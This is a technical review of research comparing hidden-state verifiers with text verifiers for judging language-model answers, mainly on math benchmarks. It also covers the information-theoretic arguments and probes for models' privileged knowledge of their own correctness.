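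Most of the mistakes were common words such as "the" and "of", whose vectors have many close neighbours. The search made these mistakes even though the information was still there. On a shared set of 100 texts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough version of Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 96 percent at 30.6 seconds per token.

With exact arithmetic and known weights, complete texts and their hidden states correspond one to one, so I(*Y*;*H*) equals I(*Y*;*X*,*O*) for every target *Y*. Injectivity means that hidden-state verifiers lose no information by not seeing the text, but it gives them no advantage over text verifiers.

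### What else a verifier would need

The equality depends on having the weights, the whole prompt and every token the generator wrote. In practice, verifiers often lack at least one of these.

A single fixed generator's weights are constants, so the text determines the hidden states even if the verifier doesn't know the weights. A verifier without the weights still has to learn from examples how this generator's texts relate to its states. If the generator varies, however, the text lacks some of the information needed to determine the hidden states. Suppose a service sends each question to one of two models at random, and both write the same answer. The hidden states depend on which model wrote it, and no verifier could tell that from the text.

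Withholding a model's reasoning also removes information. Suppose a generator writes 2,000 tokens of working before its answer, and the developer releases only the answer. The hidden states behind the answer depend on the working, which could hold up to about 34,000 bits. In the cookie problem, one version of the working might divide 96 by 16 and another might make a lucky guess, with both ending in the answer 6. Releasing a summary instead helps only to the extent that it preserves such differences. By the data processing inequality, the verifier cannot learn more about the hidden states from the summary than from the full working.

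The verifier may also lack the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the user's question. A generator might answer 6 whether its system prompt describes the user as a child or as an examiner. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the final hidden states in the two cases are almost certainly different. A verifier that sees only the question and the answer cannot tell which states occurred, unless the wording of the answer reveals it.

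If the text is changed after generation, for example by a filter that deletes a sentence, re-encoding produces the hidden states of a text that the generator never wrote. Even an unedited text can be ambiguous, because the generator might have written "96" as one token or as "9" followed by "6". Someone who had saved the original states could detect a mismatch by comparing them with the recomputed ones. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered a text correctly, the two sets of states differed by an average squared error of around 10⁻¹¹. A single wrong token raised the accumulated error by the end of the text to about ten billion times that of a correct recovery.

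Software can also change the states directly. Kuang and colleagues tried this with KV Steering, in a system where several language models work on a problem in turn. Before each handover, the method adjusts the cache by gradient steps to raise KV-PRM's score, and the next model continues from the adjusted cache. The adjustment does not appear in the text written so far, so simply re-encoding that text gives the wrong states. Repeating the adjustment would require KV-PRM's weights, the step size and the number of steps.

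Numerical differences between runs usually matter less. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With standard 64-bit numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Qasim and colleagues' claim of exactly zero error therefore depends on recomputation keeping the same order. Different hardware, or a different number of requests processed together, can change that order and shift the hidden states slightly. These shifts carry information about the hardware and its workload, which is rarely relevant to whether an answer is right. They could still affect a feature with a sharp cutoff, such as a probe with a threshold of 0.5 that scores 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in another.

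### Reasoning without tokens

Some designs let a generator compute more without writing more text. In latent reasoning, the generator feeds a hidden vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. In a looped model, the same layers run several times before each token. Both designs give a verifier less written reasoning to read, and they might seem to mean that the text no longer determines the hidden states.

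Whether the text determines the hidden states depends on whether computing them involves randomness. Suppose a generator takes 100 latent steps and then writes "6". If each step is a fixed calculation from the previous one, the prompt still determines all 100 vectors, and someone with the weights can recompute them. The same is true of a looped model, even if the number of loops varies, as long as the model's own states determine when it stops. Recomputation takes longer because it has to repeat all the extra steps.

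The equality fails if the software adds random noise to the vectors or draws each one from a probability distribution. The random draws affect later states and may not be recoverable from the text, so a verifier would need a record of the draws or of the vectors.

Withheld written reasoning can leave a larger gap in information than latent reasoning does, because its tokens are usually sampled at random and so are not determined by the prompt and the answer. Fixed latent steps involve no sampling, so the prompt determines all of them. This is little help to a verifier that cannot run the generator, since latent steps produce no text for it to read. It could have followed written reasoning if the developer had released it.

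### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot break the code. The paper therefore defines a measure of information that depends on the reader.

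The definition starts with a class of predictors 𝒱 that the reader is able to use. Each predictor *f* takes an input *Z* and gives a probability for every possible value of the target *Y*. It can also give probabilities without any input, written ∅. Its loss on one case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The remaining uncertainty for this class of readers is the lowest average loss that any of its predictors can approach:

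Hᵥ(*Y*|*Z*) = inf over *f* in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ *f*[*Z*](*Y*)]

Usable information is the amount by which the input reduces this uncertainty:

Iᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = Hᵥ(*Y*|∅) − Hᵥ(*Y*|*Z*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a narrower class, the two can differ greatly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an input can have high mutual information with a target but low usable information if it encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way. Usable information also depends on direction, since predicting *Y* from *Z* may be easier than predicting *Z* from *Y*.

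XOR gives a small example. Let *A* and *B* be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let *Y* be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pair determines *Y*, so the mutual information between the pair and *Y* is 1 bit. Suppose the reader is a linear probe, which estimates the probability that *Y* is 1 as σ(*w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *b*).

| *A* | *B* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
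| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Y* is 1 half the time whether *A* is 0 or 1, and the same is true for *B*, so there is no reason to give either bit a positive or negative weight. If all three learned numbers are zero, the probe outputs 0.5 every time and has an average loss of 1 bit. The slope of the loss is zero in every direction there, and because the loss is a convex function of the learned numbers, this is the lowest loss the probe can reach. The best guess without any input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

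A feed-forward network can compute XOR in one layer. With max(0, *x*) as its activation function, it can calculate

*C* = max(0, *A* + *B*) − 2 max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. If the hidden state contains *C*, the probe can put a large weight on it. An output of σ(20*C* − 10) gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995 in all four cases, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as desired. The usable information is now 1 bit, although *C* contains nothing that *A* and *B* did not already determine.

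The result depends on the class of readers. A slightly more capable reader might check whether at least one bit is 1 and learn a probability for *Y* in each case. If both bits are 0, *Y* is always 0. Otherwise *Y* is 1 two-thirds of the time. This reader gets about 0.31 bits of information about *Y* from *A* and *B*, and a reader that can compute XOR gets the whole bit.

Xu and colleagues describe the creation of usable information through computation as "in violation of the data processing inequality". The inequality for mutual information remains intact. Suppose a generator computes *H* from *Z*, and the class of readers includes the best guess without any input. Then

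Iᵥ(*H* → *Y*) ≤ I(*H*;*Y*) ≤ I(*Z*;*Y*)

Computation can raise usable information, but only up to the mutual information that was there from the start. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which raises the usable information in a text, while encryption lowers it.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate their point about methods with finite resources with a list of *n* entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1 at an unknown position. The list determines the position, but a reader may have time to check only the first *b* entries. On average, the reader then learns

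log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits about the position. With 1,024 entries, checking one gives about 0.01 bits, checking half gives 5.5 bits, and checking them all gives the full 10 bits. The list stays the same throughout. In general, Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given budget can extract. A larger budget can never reduce it, and no budget can raise it above the total in the available evidence.

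A verifier that has the complete text and the weights can compute the hidden states itself, so receiving them only saves computation. The hidden states are new evidence if the verifier lacks the system prompt or the generator's withheld reasoning.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this approach to what a reader with limited computing power can learn from a whole body of data. Its measure, epiplexity, counts the structure such a reader can find and leaves out whatever looks random to them. For example, the output of a pseudorandom number generator follows from a fixed calculation but looks random to a reader who cannot reverse it. A verifier without the model's weights can be in a similar position if the text determines some feature of the hidden states but the verifier cannot work out that feature from the text.

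The most relevant quantity for comparing verifiers is the usable information that hidden states add to the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one input adds for a reader that already has another. In the XOR example, *C* adds 1 usable bit for a linear probe that already has *A* and *B*, although the conditional mutual information is zero. *C* adds nothing by either measure for a reader that can compute XOR.

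The generator's computation can also make information harder to use. A text verifier can find the fourth word of an answer just by reading it, but Słowikowski and Majewski needed up to about 30 seconds per token to recover words from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, even with the model's weights. A linear probe might easily detect correctness in that layer but be unable to recover the exact wording.

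Most text verifiers are language models, so they are much more powerful than a linear probe and may recompute what the generator computed. A verifier could even contain a frozen copy of the generator, run the text through it and apply a probe to the resulting hidden states. It would then have access to the same hidden states as KV-PRM, even though its input was only text. For text verifiers without such a copy, researchers have to measure how much usable information the hidden states would add, because theory does not settle it.

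## Experiments comparing text verifiers with hidden-state verifiers

Researchers have compared verifiers trained on hidden states with text verifiers, mostly on judging whether answers to math problems are correct. The results depend heavily on which text verifier they chose.

### Two scorers built from the same model

Kuang and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison. Their text model and KV-PRM both use the same base model as the generator, and they share the same type and size of adapter, training data and objective. The labels come from a tree search over solutions to MATH training problems, in which several language models take turns as reader, planner, solver and checker. The search tries four continuations at each turn and labels each turn by how well the solutions that pass through it end.

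The two scorers differ in where the adapter is active. KV-PRM leaves all of the generator's cached keys and values unchanged and applies its adapter only to the final "?" token. The text model processes the whole solution again with the adapter active at every token, so training can change how it represents the solution.

Kuang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each scorer guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores high-scoring partial solutions more. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition.

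| Benchmark | Generator | Text model | KV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.6B | 35.55 | 35.10 |
| MATH | 4B | 65.95 | 67.15 |
| MATH | 8B | 68.92 | 69.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.6B | 57.77 | 54.74 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 93.33 | 92.87 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 95.15 | 94.62 |
| AIME 2024 | 4B | 30.00 | 33.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 8B | 36.67 | 40.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 4B | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 8B | 23.33 | 26.67 |

Including beam search and weighted voting, there are 40 comparisons. KV-PRM was more accurate in 21, less accurate in 13 and tied in 6. It led in 8 of 12 comparisons on MATH, while the text model led in 7 of 12 on GSM8K. On AIME, KV-PRM led in 10 of 16 and trailed in 2, but each year's set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.33 percentage points. With the largest generator on AIME 2024, KV-PRM led by one question, with 12 correct answers against 11. Kuang and colleagues give no error bars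 for accuracy, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

The two scorers are therefore about equally accurate. This is unsurprising because the text model starts with the generator's weights and can compute almost the same hidden states from the text.

Equal accuracy is still a good result for KV-PRM because it needs much less computation. It processes one new token where the text model processes thousands, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 900 to 4,900. The time saved is smaller, because graphics processors handle the tokens of a finished text in parallel. For a text of 4,096 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring took 4.6 milliseconds instead of 172, a factor of 37. KV-PRM also needed up to 34 times less extra memory per text. With the 8-billion-parameter generator on MATH, KV-PRM reached 68.0 percent, more than the 8-billion-parameter text model and smaller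 text models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

KV-PRM normally requires a verifier with the same architecture as the generator. Kuang and colleagues tried to relax this requirement with a trained converter, which pairs layers at similar relative depths and translates one model's keys and values into the shape another model uses. The verifier stays frozen. With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and tree search on MATH, KV-PRM built on Llama reached 59.25 percent, while versions built on Ministral and Qwen3 reached 57.00 and 55.70 percent through the converter. The text model reached 59.35 percent, and ranking by the generator's token probabilities reached 52.25 percent. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the converted versions scored 2.1 to 4.6 points lower than the native one in beam search and tree search. In weighted voting, they did slightly worse than token probabilities.

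### A text encoder trained from scratch

Li and Zhu compared their reward model, HSRM, with a text verifier that has much less in common with the generator. Two small transformer layers process the generator's last-layer vectors from the end of each reasoning step, and HSRM averages the results and converts them into one score. Training uses pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. If their scores are *s*₊ and *s*₋, the loss for the pair is

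log(1 + e^−(*s*₊ − *s*₋))

The loss is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss never compares two correct solutions to the same problem.

Li and Zhu used 500 training problems from GSM8K, 150 each from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 from AIME. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Qwen3 generators with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then measured best-of-8 accuracy on other problems from the same sets. HSRM, a hidden-state verifier with about 2 million parameters, matched or beat EORM, a text verifier with about 55 million, in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. HSRM also beat EORM in all six comparisons with three Llama generators, by 3.1 to 8.1 points.

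These parameter counts can mislead. EORM has to extract a solution's meaning from the text with only two transformer layers, while HSRM's input comes from a pretrained generator with billions of parameters, which has already done most of that processing.

Another of their tests illustrates this. Li and Zhu trained small verifiers with different inputs on GSM8K solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter generator.

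| Input | Parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | AUROC within each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with an encoder trained from scratch | 2.56M | 82.23 | 0.519 |
| Last layer, final token only | 2.12M | 86.11 | 0.691 |
| Last layer, end of each step | 2.12M | 86.32 | 0.714 |
| Top four layers, end of each step | 3.69M | 86.86 | 0.724 |
| Text and top four layers | 4.77M | 86.23 | 0.707 |

An AUROC of 0.519 is close to chance, so the text encoder learned almost nothing about which solutions to a problem were correct. The text contains that information, but the encoder started with random weights and had to learn both English and arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems. The 4.6-point gap therefore mostly measures the value of pretraining.

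Using the text as input alongside the hidden states didn't improve accuracy. The hidden states already determine the text, so the text could help only by making some information easier to use, and a weak encoder is unlikely to do that.

Li and Zhu also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a text reward model with about 7.6 billion parameters that was trained on mathematical reasoning. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but fell behind on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME. Unlike HSRM, the larger model had not been trained on solutions from these generators. A strong text verifier can thus outperform a small hidden-state verifier.

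Reading more hidden states can also make a small verifier worse. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a long draft before its answer. On MATH-500 with the 4-billion-parameter generator, HSRM's AUROC was 0.672 when HSRM read the states from both the draft and the answer, and 0.884 when it read only those from the answer. Li and Zhu suggest that states from the draft often reflect ideas that the generator later abandons. The full set of states contains at least as much information as the answer's states alone, but HSRM used it less effectively.

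### Linear readers and decision trees

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an even simpler verifier called SWIFT. For each token, SWIFT joins the vectors from all layers and computes two weighted sums. One is the token's reward, and the other becomes a weight between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average of the rewards. For example, if a solution has two tokens with rewards of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 1.7. SWIFT has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, depending on the generator.

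Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each question, and compared it with six text reward models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned one of these, EurusRM-7B, on the same questions and answers. The table shows best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three generators and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Benchmark | EurusRM-7B | EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned | SWIFT |
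|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 46.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Imbue (understanding code) | 50.8 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

These results favour hidden states more than any other comparison here, because the text model was large, pretrained and fine-tuned on the same data. SWIFT also had a higher average than the other five text reward models on all five benchmarks. Its lead on MATH is harder to interpret, since fine-tuning raised EurusRM's accuracy there by only 0.1 points. EurusRM may have trailed because the fine-tuning was ineffective, rather than because the text lacked information. That explanation works less well for the code benchmark, where fine-tuning added 12.9 points and SWIFT was still 8 points ahead. But EurusRM is a different model from the generators, and it may be worse than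 they are at understanding code.

SWIFT still did well without hidden states. A version that used only the generator's raw scores for possible next tokens averaged 52.8 percent on MATH, about the same as the best text reward model (52.9) but below the full version (57.5).

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) presents LiLaVe, a verifier that uses decision trees. LiLaVe takes the hidden states at the last 16 tokens of an answer from five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The trees use each of these 80 vectors to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the estimates. Piotrowski and colleagues trained it on 5,000 answers per benchmark and compared it with two text verifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on more than 250,000 examples.

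| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Text verifier 1 | Text verifier 2 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The numbers are AUROC over all answers. The second text verifier scored higher than LiLaVe on three benchmarks and lower on two. The first text verifier was trained on answers from Mistral-7B and the second on answers from DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, so neither was trained on answers from the generator it was judging. LiLaVe had the advantage of training on that generator's answers, but it used about a fiftieth as many examples.

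Li and Zhu mention two related systems that use hidden states. CLUE, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), judges an answer by clusters of hidden states from earlier answers, without training a neural network. ReProbe, by Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), scores each reasoning step by combining features from its tokens, so a search can drop a solution before it is finished.

### Middle layers and the last layer

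Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that the last layer discards signs of doubt because the generator doesn't need its internal confidence to choose the next token. They compare the generator to a student who knows an answer is a guess but doesn't say so on the exam. If so, a verifier should use earlier layers.

They tested the idea by training small networks on the hidden states of one layer to predict whether a generator would answer a factual question correctly. Intermediate layers worked better than the last one. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the network reached an AUROC of 0.94 when it used both the question and the answer. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.78, and HaloScope, another method based on hidden states, reached 0.87.

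Bhatnagar and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each method, model and dataset. This can favour methods that use hidden states over semantic entropy, which has no layers to choose from. Layer selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a fixed layer still gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 when they trained the network on one dataset and tested it on another. Their main comparison does not include a trained text verifier, so it cannot show whether the text contained the same signal.

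Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last layer's vector at the final token almost always determines the whole text, so the claim that the last layer loses information can be true only of usable information.

In experiments on mathematics, the choice of layer made little difference. Li and Zhu found the best results in the upper layers on GSM8K, and the last layer was often about as good as its neighbours. Using the top four layers instead of one raised accuracy from 86.32 to 86.86 percent, but results for a single layer varied by about 1.1 points between training runs. Piotrowski and colleagues found that no layer from the middle to the end of Llama 3.1 8B was clearly best. In the same model, Guo and colleagues could predict correctness with about 80 percent accuracy from any layer, and SWIFT averaged 74.5 percent with four layers and 74.6 percent with all of them.

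Kuang and colleagues found that a scorer trained only on the generator's last hidden state performed worse than KV-PRM in all nine settings they tried, by up to 3.8 points averaged across benchmarks. Four AIME questions account for most of that largest gap. The last-layer scorer was also a small output network, while KV-PRM could adapt a whole language model to the task, so the gap may reflect the scorer rather than the layer. The text model beat the last-layer scorer in eight of the nine settings, so access to hidden states does not guarantee better verification.

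Confidence about facts may fade more in later layers than signs of a calculation error do. The studies differ in their models, tasks and token positions, so they cannot show whether this is true.

### Difficulty, length and format

A verifier can get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions are easy. Suppose half the questions are easy and the generator answers 90 percent of them correctly, while the other half are hard and it answers 30 percent correctly. Three-quarters of the correct answers are then to easy questions, compared with one-eighth of the wrong ones. A scorer that only separates easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.81 over all answers, but it would be useless for best-of-N selection because it gives all answers to the same question the same score.

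Piotrowski and colleagues' results show signs of this. Hidden states at the first token of an answer predicted correctness better than chance, especially on MATH, before the generator had written any reasoning. These states probably reflect the difficulty of the question. LiLaVe's best-of-N selection also fell behind majority voting as the number of answers grew. Bhatnagar and colleagues' method can make its prediction from the question alone, with an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, which suggests that much of its signal is also about the question.

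Recognising difficulty can still be useful. Piotrowski and colleagues generated one answer, scored it with LiLaVe and sampled more answers only if the score was low. This was often more accurate than ordinary majority voting with the same number of samples. They also found that asking the generator to correct all its answers lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, while asking it to correct only the low-scoring ones raised accuracy.

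A verifier whose scores match the chance of success on one benchmark may be less accurate on others. KV-PRM was trained on MATH, where its average score for Qwen3-4B's solutions was close to their actual success rate. Its average score was too high on AIME 2024 (0.41, against a success rate of 0.18) and too low on GSM8K (0.71, against 0.92).

Measuring AUROC within each problem removes the effect of difficulty, and the results are more modest. In Li and Zhu's comparison of encoder designs, HSRM's AUROC on MATH-500 was between 0.54 and 0.60 for the four generators. Its best-of-8 accuracy with the largest generator was nearly 88 percent, but most of that came from the generator. With the 14-billion-parameter model, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 64 did not improve accuracy on MATH-500.

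Length is another possible shortcut, since generators often write more when their reasoning goes wrong. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with simple rules, such as choosing the shortest solution, the one with the fewest steps or the one with the highest token probabilities. For each of the 16 combinations of generator and benchmark, they picked the best rule after seeing the results, which favours the rules. HSRM beat that rule in 12 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, and its largest lead was 2.4 points.

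In four of these settings, the best rule used only length or the number of steps. On GSM8K with the 4-billion-parameter generator, choosing the shortest solution gave 92.2 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for HSRM. This rule requires only the text and no training. HSRM's small, fairly consistent lead suggests that it learned more than these rules capture, but doesn't show that the extra information was missing from the text.

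Format can also reveal which answers a grader will accept. Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT often gave unusually high or low values to numbers, to words such as "answer" and "boxed", and to the marker that ends the generator's turn. These values may partly reflect whether the solution finished properly and stated an answer in the expected form, which a text verifier could also learn.

### What a fair text baseline would need

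The comparisons differ in whether the text verifier had the same starting model as the generator and whether it learned from the same answers.

| Hidden-state verifier | Text verifier | Same starting model as generator | Same training answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-PRM | Text model of Kuang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | About equal |
| HSRM | EORM | No | Yes | HSRM level or ahead in 15 of 16 |
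| HSRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | No | No | Close on GSM8K, text ahead on harder sets |
| SWIFT | Fine-tuned EurusRM-7B | No | Yes | SWIFT ahead by 0.6 to 8 points |
| LiLaVe | Better of two text verifiers | Yes | No | Text ahead on three of five |

Hidden-state verifiers outperform text verifiers most clearly when the text verifier starts from a different or much weaker model than the generator. When the text verifier starts from the same model as the generator and trains on the same answers, the advantage nearly disappears. This pattern is consistent with much of the benefit coming from the generator's ability to represent the problem, which a capable text verifier also has. However, there are only five comparisons, and they differ in many other ways.

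A fair test would give both verifiers the same answers, labels and training objective, and put comparable effort into tuning each one. The text verifier should be at least as good at the task as the generator. The test should measure ranking within each problem, include length and token probabilities as baselines, and repeat training several times. It should also include a trained generative verifier, which none of these experiments used. Such a verifier could redo a calculation that a single scoring pass has to judge at once.

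If the text verifier contains a frozen copy of the generator, any difference in results must come from the part that turns the hidden states into a score. Such a test can compare how much compute the verifiers use, but it cannot show how much another model would miss by reading only the text. Measuring that requires a different model as the text verifier, which makes differences in ability hard to avoid.

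### Cost, training data and information

The strongest argument for hidden-state verifiers is that they need less compute, because generation has already produced the hidden states. HSRM needs about 100,000 times less arithmetic per candidate than the 7-billion-parameter text model it nearly matches on GSM8K. This makes it practical to score more candidates, or to score every step during generation. KV-PRM also uses much less compute than a text model with the same starting point, so its savings do not depend on a weak baseline.

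Hidden-state verifiers can also work with little training data. HSRM reached 83.4 percent on GSM8K after training on solutions to 25 problems and 86.2 percent with 500. SWIFT used 48,000 labelled answers, while the text reward models used from 160,000 to at least 1.5 million examples. However, those text models had to work for many generators and tasks, whereas SWIFT needs new training for each generator. Still, a developer who has one generator and a few hundred problems with known answers can build a useful verifier quickly. HSRM also beat EORM at every generator size when Li and Zhu trained both on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested them on OlympiadBench, so it had learned more than patterns specific to its training dataset.

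The developers could fairly add that few people have a perfect text verifier. If a hidden-state verifier makes better decisions than the text verifiers people can run in practice, it hardly matters to a user that the text contained the same information in principle. SWIFT's lead over a fine-tuned model with more than 20,000 times as many parameters strongly supports this argument.

It is harder to show that hidden states hold information that a strong text verifier lacks. The most relevant evidence is that combining SWIFT with text reward models improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, though not noticeably on MATH. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of scorer catch different errors. But combining two different text verifiers can also improve accuracy, because their mistakes partly cancel out, and Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison. Another control would be to train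 the same small verifier on a different model's hidden states for the same text.

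## Whether a generator's own states hold information that outsiders lack

A verifier that reads a generator's hidden states can do well either because the generator represents text well, as another capable model would, or because its states contain something specific to that generator. A classifier trained on another model's hidden states for the same text can help distinguish these explanations. If it works just as well, the other model's states can replace the generator's own. If it works less well, the generator may have privileged information, meaning information in its hidden states that another model reading the same text cannot supply.

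### The test for privileged information

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden state as having a public part and a private part. The public part represents features of the question that any model can pick up, such as its subject and the people it mentions. The private part is specific to one model and helps predict whether that model will answer correctly. It might record, for example, whether the model recalled a fact.

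In the test, a target model answers a set of questions and researchers grade its answers. They then train two probes to predict the grades, one from the target's own hidden states and one from another model's hidden states for the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues call these the self-probe and the external probe, and they call the self-probe's lead over the best external probe the premium gap.

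Model A's states can predict A's grades better than model B's states do without holding privileged information. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 with A's states and 0.77 with B's. If A's states also predict B's grades better than B's own states do, A probably just has better representations. The evidence for privileged information is stronger if each model's states are best at predicting that model's own grades.

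The test concerns usable information, because an outsider with the generator's weights could recover every hidden state by re-encoding the text. It measures what outsiders with limited training and no access to the weights fail to work out.

### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of this test with fine-tuned language models instead of probes. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded their answers. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict whether its own answers or the other model's were correct, and tested it on about 3,500 more. The predictor saw either the question alone or the question with the answer.

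| Whose answers | Predictor | Question only: accuracy (%) | Question only: AUROC | With answer: accuracy (%) | With answer: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1 | 0.763 | 84.6 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8 | 0.732 | 84.4 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2 | 0.753 | 84.4 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6 | 0.747 | 80.7 | 0.788 |

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen gets 83.5 percent of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3 percent. A predictor that knows the right answer can compare it with the given answer without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

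Hiding the answer removes this advantage, leaving the two predictors with almost the same accuracy. These accuracies reveal little, because always predicting "correct" would do about as well. AUROC is more informative. Averaged over the two targets, it is 0.755 when a model predicts itself and 0.743 when it predicts the other. Xiao and colleagues also report AUROC without the answer for two pairs of smaller models. Averaged the same way, self-prediction leads by 0.009 in one pair and 0.005 in the other. All three differences point towards privileged information, but they are tiny and have no error bars.

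The difference reverses when the answer is visible. The large pair's average AUROC is 0.813 for self-prediction and 0.830 for predicting the other model. One possible reason is that whatever led a model to write a wrong answer also leads it to rate that answer as right, while another model is less likely to make the same mistake. In a comparison of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers.

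Xiao and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. They conclude that predicting correctness is a skill learned from records of past successes and failures and does not rely on introspection. However, their scores cover all the test questions, including the many that both models get right or both get wrong.

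### How agreement hides a difference

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these shared successes and failures can hide privileged information. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). Their probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. External probes used the states of the other two models or of an embedding model, which turns text into a vector for search and comparison.

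On the full test sets, self-probes showed no general advantage. Gemma's had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models' answers were correct. This suggests that Gemma has better representations in general, rather than special access to its own correctness.

The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. With this much overlap, a probe can look like a good predictor of one model's correctness when it only has information about the other's. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, and both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10. Suppose also that B's hidden states reveal perfectly whether B will be right but contain nothing specific to A. A probe that reads B's hidden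 states and predicts that A will be right whenever B is will be correct on 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.76.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes separately on questions where two models had opposite results, but trained them on all kinds of questions. If they had trained the probes only on these disagreements, the external probe could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. In the example, this would predict A's results perfectly, because A is right on these 20 questions exactly when B is wrong.

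On the disagreements, self-probes beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of factual dataset and model. The advantage was about 5 percent, but this does not mean 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

(self − best external) / (1 − best external)

In an extended comparison that added Qwen3-32B, the raw gain for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8 percent of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best external probe and about 0.53 for Gemma's self-probe. The self-probe was only slightly better than guessing on these questions. On the full TriviaQA set, the same calculation gives about 0.73 and 0.75.

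Disagreements also put the external probe at a disadvantage. In the example, B's success is a helpful clue on 80 questions and a misleading one on the other 20. A premium gap on those 20 may therefore arise partly because the outsider's private information misleads its probe. The models would still have private information, but the gap would overstate how much a self-probe helps on ordinary questions.

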